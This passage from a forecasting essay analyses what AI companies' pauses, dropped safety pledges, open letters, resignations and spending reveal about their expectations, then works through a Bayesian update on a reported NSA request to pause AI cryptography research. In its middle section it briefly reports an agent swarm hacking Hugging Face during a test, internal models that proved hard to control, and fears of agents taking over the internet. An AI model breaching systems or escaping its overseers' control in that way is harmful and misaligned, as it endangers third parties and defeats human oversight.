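| Accept a binding agreement that both stop | 50 | 100% | 10% |

The sceptic's inference is therefore weakest where people most often use it, against a company that won't stop alone. It gets weaker as more companies join the race. With ten equal companies, each would give up only 10 in sales by stopping, but might remove only 1 percent of the risk. The break-even probability would then be 200 percent, so even a company certain of disaster would not stop alone.

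Refusing a binding agreement is much better evidence. In the example, a company that refused one would have to think the probability of disaster was at most 10 percent. Outsiders would also need to know who else had signed, because if foreign developers stayed out and the agreement removed only half the risk, that limit would rise to 20 percent. A promise that nobody can enforce is weaker evidence. Two companies that put the probability between 25 and 50 percent would stop if they trusted each other to, but a company that put it below 25 percent would break its promise even if the other kept its own.

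The inference also holds when a company would lose little by stopping alone and would greatly reduce the risk. If it is the only company with a dangerous capability, it can remove most of the immediate risk by withholding it. Suppose withholding it would cost 5 in sales and remove nine-tenths of the risk. A company that released it anyway would have to think disaster no more than about 1 percent likely. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, when no rival had an equally strong model on sale, outsiders could fairly have concluded that it thought the hacking risk was small.

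All these figures count only the company's own losses, so the bounds would be higher for a company that could go bankrupt before bearing the full 500. Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. Liability would make a refusal to stop more informative, because a company that stopped would no longer risk paying for damage done by its own model, even if its rival carried on.

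### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Although the race makes pausing unattractive, Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. This promise did not depend on what rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy removed it on 24 February 2026.

*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor cites this remark and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

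In the example, stopping alone slightly reduced the risk, whereas Anthropic claimed that it could increase the risk. Suppose that A's withdrawal raised the probability of disaster from 20 to 22 percent because a careless rival would take the lead. Stopping would then cost A 50 in sales and another 10 in expected losses, and the more dangerous A thought the technology was, the worse stopping would look. A company that sincerely believes stopping alone adds to the risk will never do it, so outsiders can't infer from its refusal how much danger it expects. But they can't check the belief, and it's a very convenient one for a company that sells AI.

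Dropping the promise is slightly more likely to mean that Anthropic expected strong models than that it no longer feared them. A company that expects only weak models loses nothing by keeping such a promise, while breaking it damages the company's reputation, so Anthropic had more reason to drop it if it thought it might soon have to honour it. This is weak evidence, since the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, and either could have led it to drop the promise whatever it expected of its models.

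The change made Anthropic's later promises harder to rely on. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

### Who called for a slowdown, and who slowed down

On 28 July employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Dario Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,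 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They were asking for a way to make an agreement between competitors binding, which is what people would want if they feared danger but wouldn't stop alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents had hacked into the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

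The essay also gives the sceptic some support, but only about the past. Amodei thinks pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. So when Anthropic did not pause that year, its chief executive did think the models then available were too weak to justify it. Someone who drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's conduct in 2026 would have missed that Amodei has said he changed his mind.

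In November Amodei proposed legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

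Critics thought the 14-day wait was trivial. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the proposal's effect. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by only 126, because researchers would keep working with an earlier AI model that was only slightly weaker.

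If the earlier model is nearly as good as the new one, waiting 60 days should do Anthropic little harm, and its decision to wait only 14 suggests that it saw little benefit in a longer wait unless rivals waited too. If the new model is much better at research, waiting does the company a lot of harm, so Anthropic must expect a lot from it. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but neither possibility requires Anthropic to expect little of its models.

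Amodei's opposition to a general pause is more telling, because competition with rivals explains only part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The race can explain "infeasible", but a company that wanted everyone to stop would not call a pause undesirable. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This comes close to accepting the sceptic's premise that people who expected disaster would stop. Outsiders can reasonably infer that Amodei thinks careful developers can keep the chance of catastrophe low. But Amodei also fears that AI agents might take over the internet within a year, so outsiders can't infer low expectations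 of capability.

The claim that nobody has stopped was also partly false by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its model training. *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reported a second pause by late September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, and how Anthropic said within days that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would not have slowed down alone. But the slowdown was brief. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company was preparing to release Astra widely, with its strongest hacking abilities reserved for trusted testers. A company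 gives up far less in a short pause like these than it would by leaving the race, so such pauses imply much less fear.

### Warnings that suit the people who give them

Another reply to the warnings is that companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that President Trump's allies dismissed the calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that helps design approval rules so expensive that makers of generic copies can't enter the market. Amodei has asked for government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and the article argues that this would hold back developers who let anyone download their models.

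This explanation fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Tests that a large company can easily afford would burden small competitors most. A waiting period would mainly burden the leading companies, because it applies to those whose new models advance the frontier and gives the others time to catch up. An established company that only wanted protection would have little reason to propose one, although it might benefit from slowing the one or two rivals that could overtake it. A self-interested company could also believe its own warnings, as Anthropic might have done when it withheld Mythos Preview.

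On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have thought the warnings exaggerated. Building the technology despite the warnings would look hypocritical if Anthropic privately expected little danger, and reckless if it expected a great deal. Competition could lead a company to keep building even if it sincerely believed its own warnings, but that doesn't show that it is right to do so.

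### Statements, letters, resignations and money

Outsiders have several other kinds of evidence about what insiders expect. Some kinds require more sacrifice than others from the people who provide them, and some don't concern capability at all.

| Evidence | Cost to the person or company | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Little, and it may please investors | Capability, if it includes a dated forecast; otherwise mostly risk |
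| Signed letter | Little, once the boss has signed too | Mostly risk, with a vague expectation of faster progress |
| Anonymous testimony | The source's job, if the employer finds out | Capability and risk, when the source has seen unreleased models |
| Resignation | Salary and some shares | Mostly risk and the employer's conduct |
| Investment | Billions of dollars if demand disappoints | Capability, but not danger |

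Company statements are easy to make, but some of them can be checked. Amodei's forecast about swarms expires in September 2027, so outsiders can then compare it with events. OpenAI responded to the July letter by saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to slow it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). That statement has no date and could hardly turn out to be wrong.

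The most direct testimony came on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. According to these sources, the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problem fixable. This testimony concerns existing systems, which insiders know much better than they know the future. The sources also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, so the staff who kept working through the year had not been expecting such progress. However, the anonymous sources may overrepresent worried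 people, who have more reason to contact a journalist than contented ones.

Staff and executives may also disagree, but the sceptic's argument assumes that a company has a single view. Mills' sources feared that executives would put profits before safety. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), had the impression that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the executives who keep building do not secretly expect less than their staff. Marks thought they continued because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals, which is also the explanation the companies would give.

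In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Coxon left about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. People who resign lose their salary and usually any shares they have not yet earned, so resigning in protest is a costlier signal than signing a statement. But Coxon's main charge was that the companies were gambling with people's lives, which is a judgement about risk and conduct. Someone could resign for that reason even if the company's models were no more capable than outsiders supposed.

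One resignation is weaker evidence than it seems, because large companies have many employees who might resign. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a year when its unreleased models are alarming, and a 1 in 5,000 chance in an ordinary year. At least one such resignation happens in about 99 percent of alarming years and 63 percent of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Three or more happen in about 88 percent of alarming years and 8 percent of ordinary ones, a ratio of about 11. The second ratio would be lower in practice, because one resignation can encourage others.

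Continuing to build costs a great deal of money, so a lack of restraint is evidence that insiders expect a lot, the opposite of what the sceptic concludes. Suppose a company commits $50 billion to data centres that will earn $200 billion if its models become able to do most skilled office work and $20 billion if they do not. The commitment makes sense only if the company thinks its models have at least a 17 percent chance of becoming that capable. A company that expected little would have stopped to save money, though a company might also have stopped because it expected disaster.

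Investors supply much of the money, so spending partly reflects what investors believe, and a company can persuade them with the same easily made statements. Spending can also seem too low for what a company says it expects. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for someone who expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. A company that buys chips a year too early may go bankrupt, so cautious spending may reflect doubt about when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether it will. Heavy spending does not show that a company thinks its models are safe, just as loosened chip controls did not show that officials expected little of AI. A company would buy the same chips for a dangerous model as for a harmless one if both sold equally well.

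## How far should a forecaster update on a new restriction?

Most people don't work out a likelihood ratio when they hear of a restriction. Psychologists have studied how people do react, mainly by giving them information about the radio waves from mobile phones and masts. Scientists have established no health risk from this radiation below legal limits, but many authorities have taken or recommended precautions, often hoping to calm the public.

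### How people react to precautions

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether reading about precautions changes how threatened people feel. Their 246 participants, mostly students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, all read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits for mobile phone masts adequate. Three groups also read about one precaution each: a recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible, a demand by local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter where people spend long periods. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

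The groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that did not, although for the first precaution the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Wiedemann and Schütz did not report the size of the effect, but their statistics imply that it was small, with the precautions accounting for just under 5 percent of the variation in ratings.

The Swiss limits did not alarm readers noticeably more than the vague recommendation did, even though a more burdensome restriction implies a stronger belief. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Participants reacted to the precaution, but giving half of them a reason for it, that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, made no detectable difference.

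In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was a call to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. Perceived threat did not rise significantly, but trust in public health protection fell. Wiedemann, Schütz and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in nine countries, published in 2013, which varied the type of precaution and how the text presented it. The results differed from country to country and only partly supported the original finding, with weaker and less frequent effects. They did not support the hope that precautions reassure people.

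Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) report the largest contrary finding in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*. They randomly gave 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece one of three texts: basic information, the same information with tips for reducing exposure, or the information and tips with an explanation of what "precaution" means. The tips did not make people significantly more worried (3.44 out of 7, against 3.31 for the basic text), and trust in the authorities hardly changed.

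One rating did rise, that of how dangerous phones are for someone who takes no precautions. It was 4.26 among people who had read the tips, against 3.90 among those who had read the basic text. The effect size, d, was 0.27, which means a randomly chosen reader of the tips would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the basic text about 58 percent of the time. The explanation of precaution, which the researchers had hoped would reassure people, left them more worried than the basic text did, at 3.61.

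Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of earlier studies because the texts described a different kind of precaution. Earlier texts mostly described measures that authorities had imposed, which may make people feel that others control their situation, while the newer ones offered advice that people could follow themselves. Restrictions on AI resemble the imposed measures.

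Readers of the tips thought unprotected use was more dangerous but did not feel more worried, perhaps because they now knew how to protect themselves. That was a sensible reaction, and a forecaster should likewise separate the danger if nobody acts from the danger that remains once the restriction is in place.

People's prior beliefs mattered far more than the text they read. Greek participants averaged 4.30 on the worry scale and Germans 2.55. Country accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in worry, and the choice of text for 0.6 percent.

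None of these experiments can show whether people updated by the right amount, because participants rated feelings instead of giving probabilities, read one short text and gained nothing by being accurate. They also didn't test forecasters, who state probabilities and can check them against what happens. The experiments do show that people often take a precaution as a sign of danger without paying much attention to how strong it is, and forecasters may do the same.

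Experts differed over the NSA's warning in December 2026. Garrett observed that people had interpreted the same document as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

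### Which cases people get to see

A forecaster needs to know how often restrictions have preceded strong capabilities, but the cases that come to mind are a biased sample. Suppose the feared capability followed 20 of 100 past restrictions. Historians and journalists remember 16 of those 20, because something dramatic happened, but only 8 of the other 80. The capability arrived in two thirds of the remembered cases but only one fifth of all cases.

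Anyone who studies only restrictions will also miss capabilities released without any restraint, and so overestimate how reliably developers hold back their most important systems. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, free to anyone who signed up, and it changed public expectations of AI far more than GPT-2, which OpenAI had carefully released in stages.

Other restrictions are secret, like the government's limits on unreleased models that VandeHei reported. The government also discussed encryption with the companies for months before the public learned of it. Suppose outsiders know of restrictions on 3 of 30 ordinary models, a rate of 10 percent, but officials have secretly held up another 6, making the true rate 30 percent. If officials restrict 90 percent of dangerous models, the likelihood ratio is 3, not the 9 that outsiders would calculate. The lower ratio applies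 when a restriction becomes known through a leak, provided that leaks are equally likely for dangerous and ordinary models.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic withheld the later results that did, so anyone who judged AI's abilities from the published attacks would have underestimated them.

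On 28 November, a week before the companies confirmed their findings, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. One reason for suspicion was that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the fields in which AI had recently helped to prove theorems. Cook thought this was evidence but not proof, and the suspicion turned out to be right. Flerov had drawn the same kind of conclusion in 1942 from missing physics papers.

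Forecasts are hardest to score when the restriction prevents the outcome that would test them. If websites replace their encryption before an attack becomes practical, nobody will suffer and the warning will look exaggerated. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by predicting what someone will be able to do instead of what harm will follow. But a pause in research can also delay the capability, so even that forecast may fail because people took the warning seriously.

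The best remedy for selective memory is to record restrictions as they happen, including the dull ones, and to note the capability each was supposed to prevent.

### A procedure for updating

A forecaster can work through a new restriction in five steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, with a date and a test that could prove it wrong.
2. List the other reasons someone might have had for the restriction.
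3. Estimate how probable the restriction would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false.
4. Group together signals that come from the same source, and count each group once.
5. Decide in advance what later evidence would raise or lower the estimate.

The events of December 2026 make a good test because the outcome is still unknown. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier, before rumours of a breakthrough began, so it was not reacting to them.

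Accounts of the restriction vary. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites Reuters for the weaker report that the agency was considering limits. The companies have not confirmed the request, but they have confirmed that they restricted access to their findings.

#### The claim

"AI threatens encryption" is too vague to score. A better claim is that by December 2031 someone will be able to work out a 256-bit elliptic-curve or 2,048-bit RSA private key, using ordinary computers, for less than $10 million. This excludes quantum computers, which need a separate forecast, and older, shorter keys, which are already weak. The price limit excludes attacks that cryptographers would count as a break but nobody could afford to carry out.

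Suppose a forecaster gave this claim a 5 percent chance before hearing of the restriction. The figure is only illustrative, and there were arguments for higher and lower ones. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. Cook argued, however, that proving a result mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would not break any encryption, because an attack requires a new idea. But Anthropic's July attacks had already shown that AI could find such ideas.

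The forecaster should set the starting estimate using only what was known before the restriction. That includes the July attacks, so using them again as evidence after the restriction would count them twice.

#### Rival explanations

The companies may have found a real weakness that will never become practical to exploit. VandeHei reports another motive, a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the research. Officials with that fear might want to stop even partial progress, so their request would not show that a practical attack was close.

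Some rival explanations fit the NSA's public advisory better than its private request. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) attributes the urgency to how slowly government moves. Federal agencies were due to adopt DNSSEC, a system that protects the internet's address book from forgery, by December 2009, and some federal domains still lack it. The NSA also had its own deadline of 1 January 2027 to publicise. Neither explains why it would privately ask companies to stop doing research.

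Hurst agrees that the advisory's list of approved methods is weak evidence, and would expect the same choices "with or without a new attack".

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, conjectures that the NSA has long had an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves and is warning the public only now because AI has found the same weakness. This is a rival explanation for the warning, but it supports the forecaster's claim, because if Wang is right, someone can already break these curves. A forecaster should therefore check whether the claim would be true under each explanation.

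#### The probabilities

If a practical attack is coming by 2031, the NSA would very probably have asked for a pause (90 percent in this illustration). The remaining 10 percent covers cases in which the agency decided against a pause or did not know of any progress, perhaps because someone outside the agency will develop the attack.

The probability of a request if no practical attack is coming is harder to estimate. Suppose in a quarter of such cases the companies find a weakness that looks serious but never becomes practical, and the agency asks for a pause in 90 percent of those. In the other three quarters they find nothing serious, but the agency asks anyway 10 percent of the time, out of caution or fear of theft. The total is 22.5 + 7.5, or 30 percent.

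The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Of 1,000 imagined futures, 50 contain a practical attack and 950 do not. The agency asks for a pause in 45 of the first group and 285 of the second. A practical attack therefore occurs in 45 of the 330 futures with a request, or about 14 percent. The request raises the forecaster's estimate from 5 percent to about 14 percent, so a practical attack still probably won't occur.

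The 285 include futures in which the pause itself prevents an attack. If pauses work well, there are more such futures, and a pause is weaker evidence that an attack will actually happen.

### What the companies' statement adds

Outsiders learned several new facts from the joint statement of 5 December. A forecaster should assign each fact its own likelihood ratio, given what they already know.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found real weaknesses, which rules out the futures in which the agency asked for a pause although nobody had found anything serious. In the illustration, 214 of the 285 futures without a practical attack remain. If 43 of the 45 futures with one also remain, the estimated chance of a practical attack rises from 14 to about 17 percent.

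The companies also wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They would probably write that either way, since an attack that becomes practical in 2030 isn't an immediate threat in 2026. If they would write it 80 percent of the time when a practical attack is coming and 95 percent of the time when one isn't, the estimate falls back to about 14 percent.

The wording matters too. Three American agencies had written that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda pointed out that this could be true even if an attack already works, as long as only a few organisations can afford it. The companies' phrase "to the public" allows for the same possibility, because an attack costing millions of dollars per key would threaten diplomats long before it threatened shoppers.

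The companies' plans for their own systems are better evidence than their reassurance. They have brought forward their move to post-quantum methods, once several years away, to the first half of 2027. Hurrying costs money and takes engineers away from other work. But the companies also had another reason to hurry, because they had just urged everyone else to and would have looked insincere otherwise. If the new plan is one and a half times as likely when a practical attack is coming as when it is not, the estimate rises to about 20 percent.

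British officials responded differently. They confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, but the National Cyber Security Centre kept the timetable it had published in 2025, according to Hurst. It advises owners of critical systems to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031 and says most other users can take a measured approach. Keeping the timetable should move a forecaster's estimate back towards 14 percent if the British had seen the same findings as the Americans, but it should count for little if they had seen less.

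#### Goldwasser's response

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, responded publicly on 4 December. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that, on the available evidence, the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Part of that evidence was the agencies' assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A forecaster who had already accounted for that assessment should not count it again because she repeated it. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in encryption.

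Her argument about the pause is more useful. She favours caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would delay an attack only a little, and it would have prevented an attack in only a few of the 285 futures.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their statement and announced no pause. They also defended their practice of testing what their models can do in cryptography before release. This suggests the request reflects the NSA's view of the danger more than the companies' own. The limits on access to the findings are better evidence of what the companies believe, although they consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

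### Counting each source once

By 5 December, a forecaster following the news would have come across at least five alarming signals:

- Chen's instruction to OpenAI's staff
- the NSA's private request
- the NSA's public advisory
- a late-night statement by eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft
- Prince's warning.

If each had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the forecaster multiplied them all together, the estimate would jump from 5 to 93 percent.

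Treating the five signals as independent evidence would be a serious mistake, because they probably all stem from the same few discoveries. Once the NSA had issued its warning, large technology companies would almost certainly have endorsed it whether or not a practical attack was coming, so their statement has a likelihood ratio of about one. To test whether a signal adds new information, a forecaster can ask how surprising it would have been to someone who already knew about the others.

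Shostack recommends four analyses of the NSA's advisory, including those by Valsorda, Hurst and Soghoian. Reading them helps a forecaster estimate the probabilities better, but all four interpret the same public documents, so the analysts' concern should not count as four separate pieces of evidence. The fall in Bitcoin's price adds even less evidence, since the traders had read the same news.

Anthropic's papers of 30 November on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards came out in the same week, but they should not change a forecast about ordinary computers by much. Goldwasser notes that the attack they describe needs a quantum computer, and the companies wrote that the withheld weaknesses are unrelated.

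The two companies' findings are closer to independent, because researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI made them separately. This suggests that other developers, including foreign ones, could do the same. The companies have not disclosed whether they found the same weakness. If it was the same one, that would be stronger evidence that others will find it soon.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how the result changes with the starting estimate and with the probability that the NSA would ask for a pause even if no practical attack were coming. The probability that it would ask if an attack were coming is fixed at 90 percent.

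| Starting estimate | Pause requested in 10% of futures without an attack | In 30% | In 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 69% | 43% | 27% |

A forecaster's starting estimate matters most. People who disagreed about AI's mathematical abilities in November will still disagree in December, even if they interpret the restriction exactly the same way. Similarly, in the radiation study, the text that Greeks and Germans read did little to close the gap between them.

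The rate at which the agency would ask for a pause without good cause matters almost as much, and outsiders know less about it than about any other input. VandeHei's report of secret restrictions is a reason to estimate this rate as higher than the public record suggests. A forecaster with time to research only one number should research this one, for instance by asking former officials how readily the agency intervenes.

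The 90 percent figure matters much less. With the other inputs unchanged, raising it to 100 percent increases the result only from 14 to 15 percent, and lowering it to 60 percent reduces the result to about 10 percent. Yet people tend to think hardest about this number, because they picture the frightening explanation and notice how well the restriction fits it.

How far to update also depends on the exact claim. The joint statement would settle whether AI had found any mathematical weakness in widely used encryption, but the 14 percent estimate is only for an affordable attack by 2031. A forecaster who read "Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses" as "encryption is broken" would be mistaking evidence of a weakness for evidence of such an attack.

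### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be an attack that anyone can run. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, a full attack is extremely easy to check. Researchers can share the code, and others can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few hours. A claimed speed-up is harder to verify if the attack is still too slow to run, because experts have to check the mathematics even when a computer has checked the proof.

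If the companies eventually publish their methods, the number of steps the attack takes will matter more than whether the curve is called "broken". If the new attack on a 256-bit curve takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a fleet of computers performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the same fleet would need two weeks. A 2¹⁰⁰-step attack should bring the estimate down to around the original 5 percent or below, unless researchers were improving the attack quickly, and a 2⁸⁰-step attack should raise it to near certainty.

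The estimate should also rise if the government banned 256-bit curves at short notice, or if it brought forward its 2030 and 2031 deadlines and cited attacks that run on ordinary computers. The estimate should fall a little if the government kept those deadlines after its experts had studied the findings for a year.

Bitcoin provides an unusual public test of whether anyone can break its curve, because an attacker could steal coins from old wallets. Hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets that had been idle since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure types of address, according to a report that Tsai quotes. Most likely, their owners were worried. A wave of thefts from such wallets would be strong evidence of an attack. The absence of thefts is only weak evidence against one, because an intelligence agency would not reveal its best tool to steal some coins.

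More expressions of concern from people who have read only the public documents should not change the estimate.

If no practical attack becomes public, the estimate should fall slowly. Suppose an attack, if one is coming, is equally likely to arrive at any time in the five years and would become public at once. Two years without one would then lower the estimate from 14 to about 9 percent by December 2028. The actual fall should be smaller, because whoever has the attack may keep it secret.
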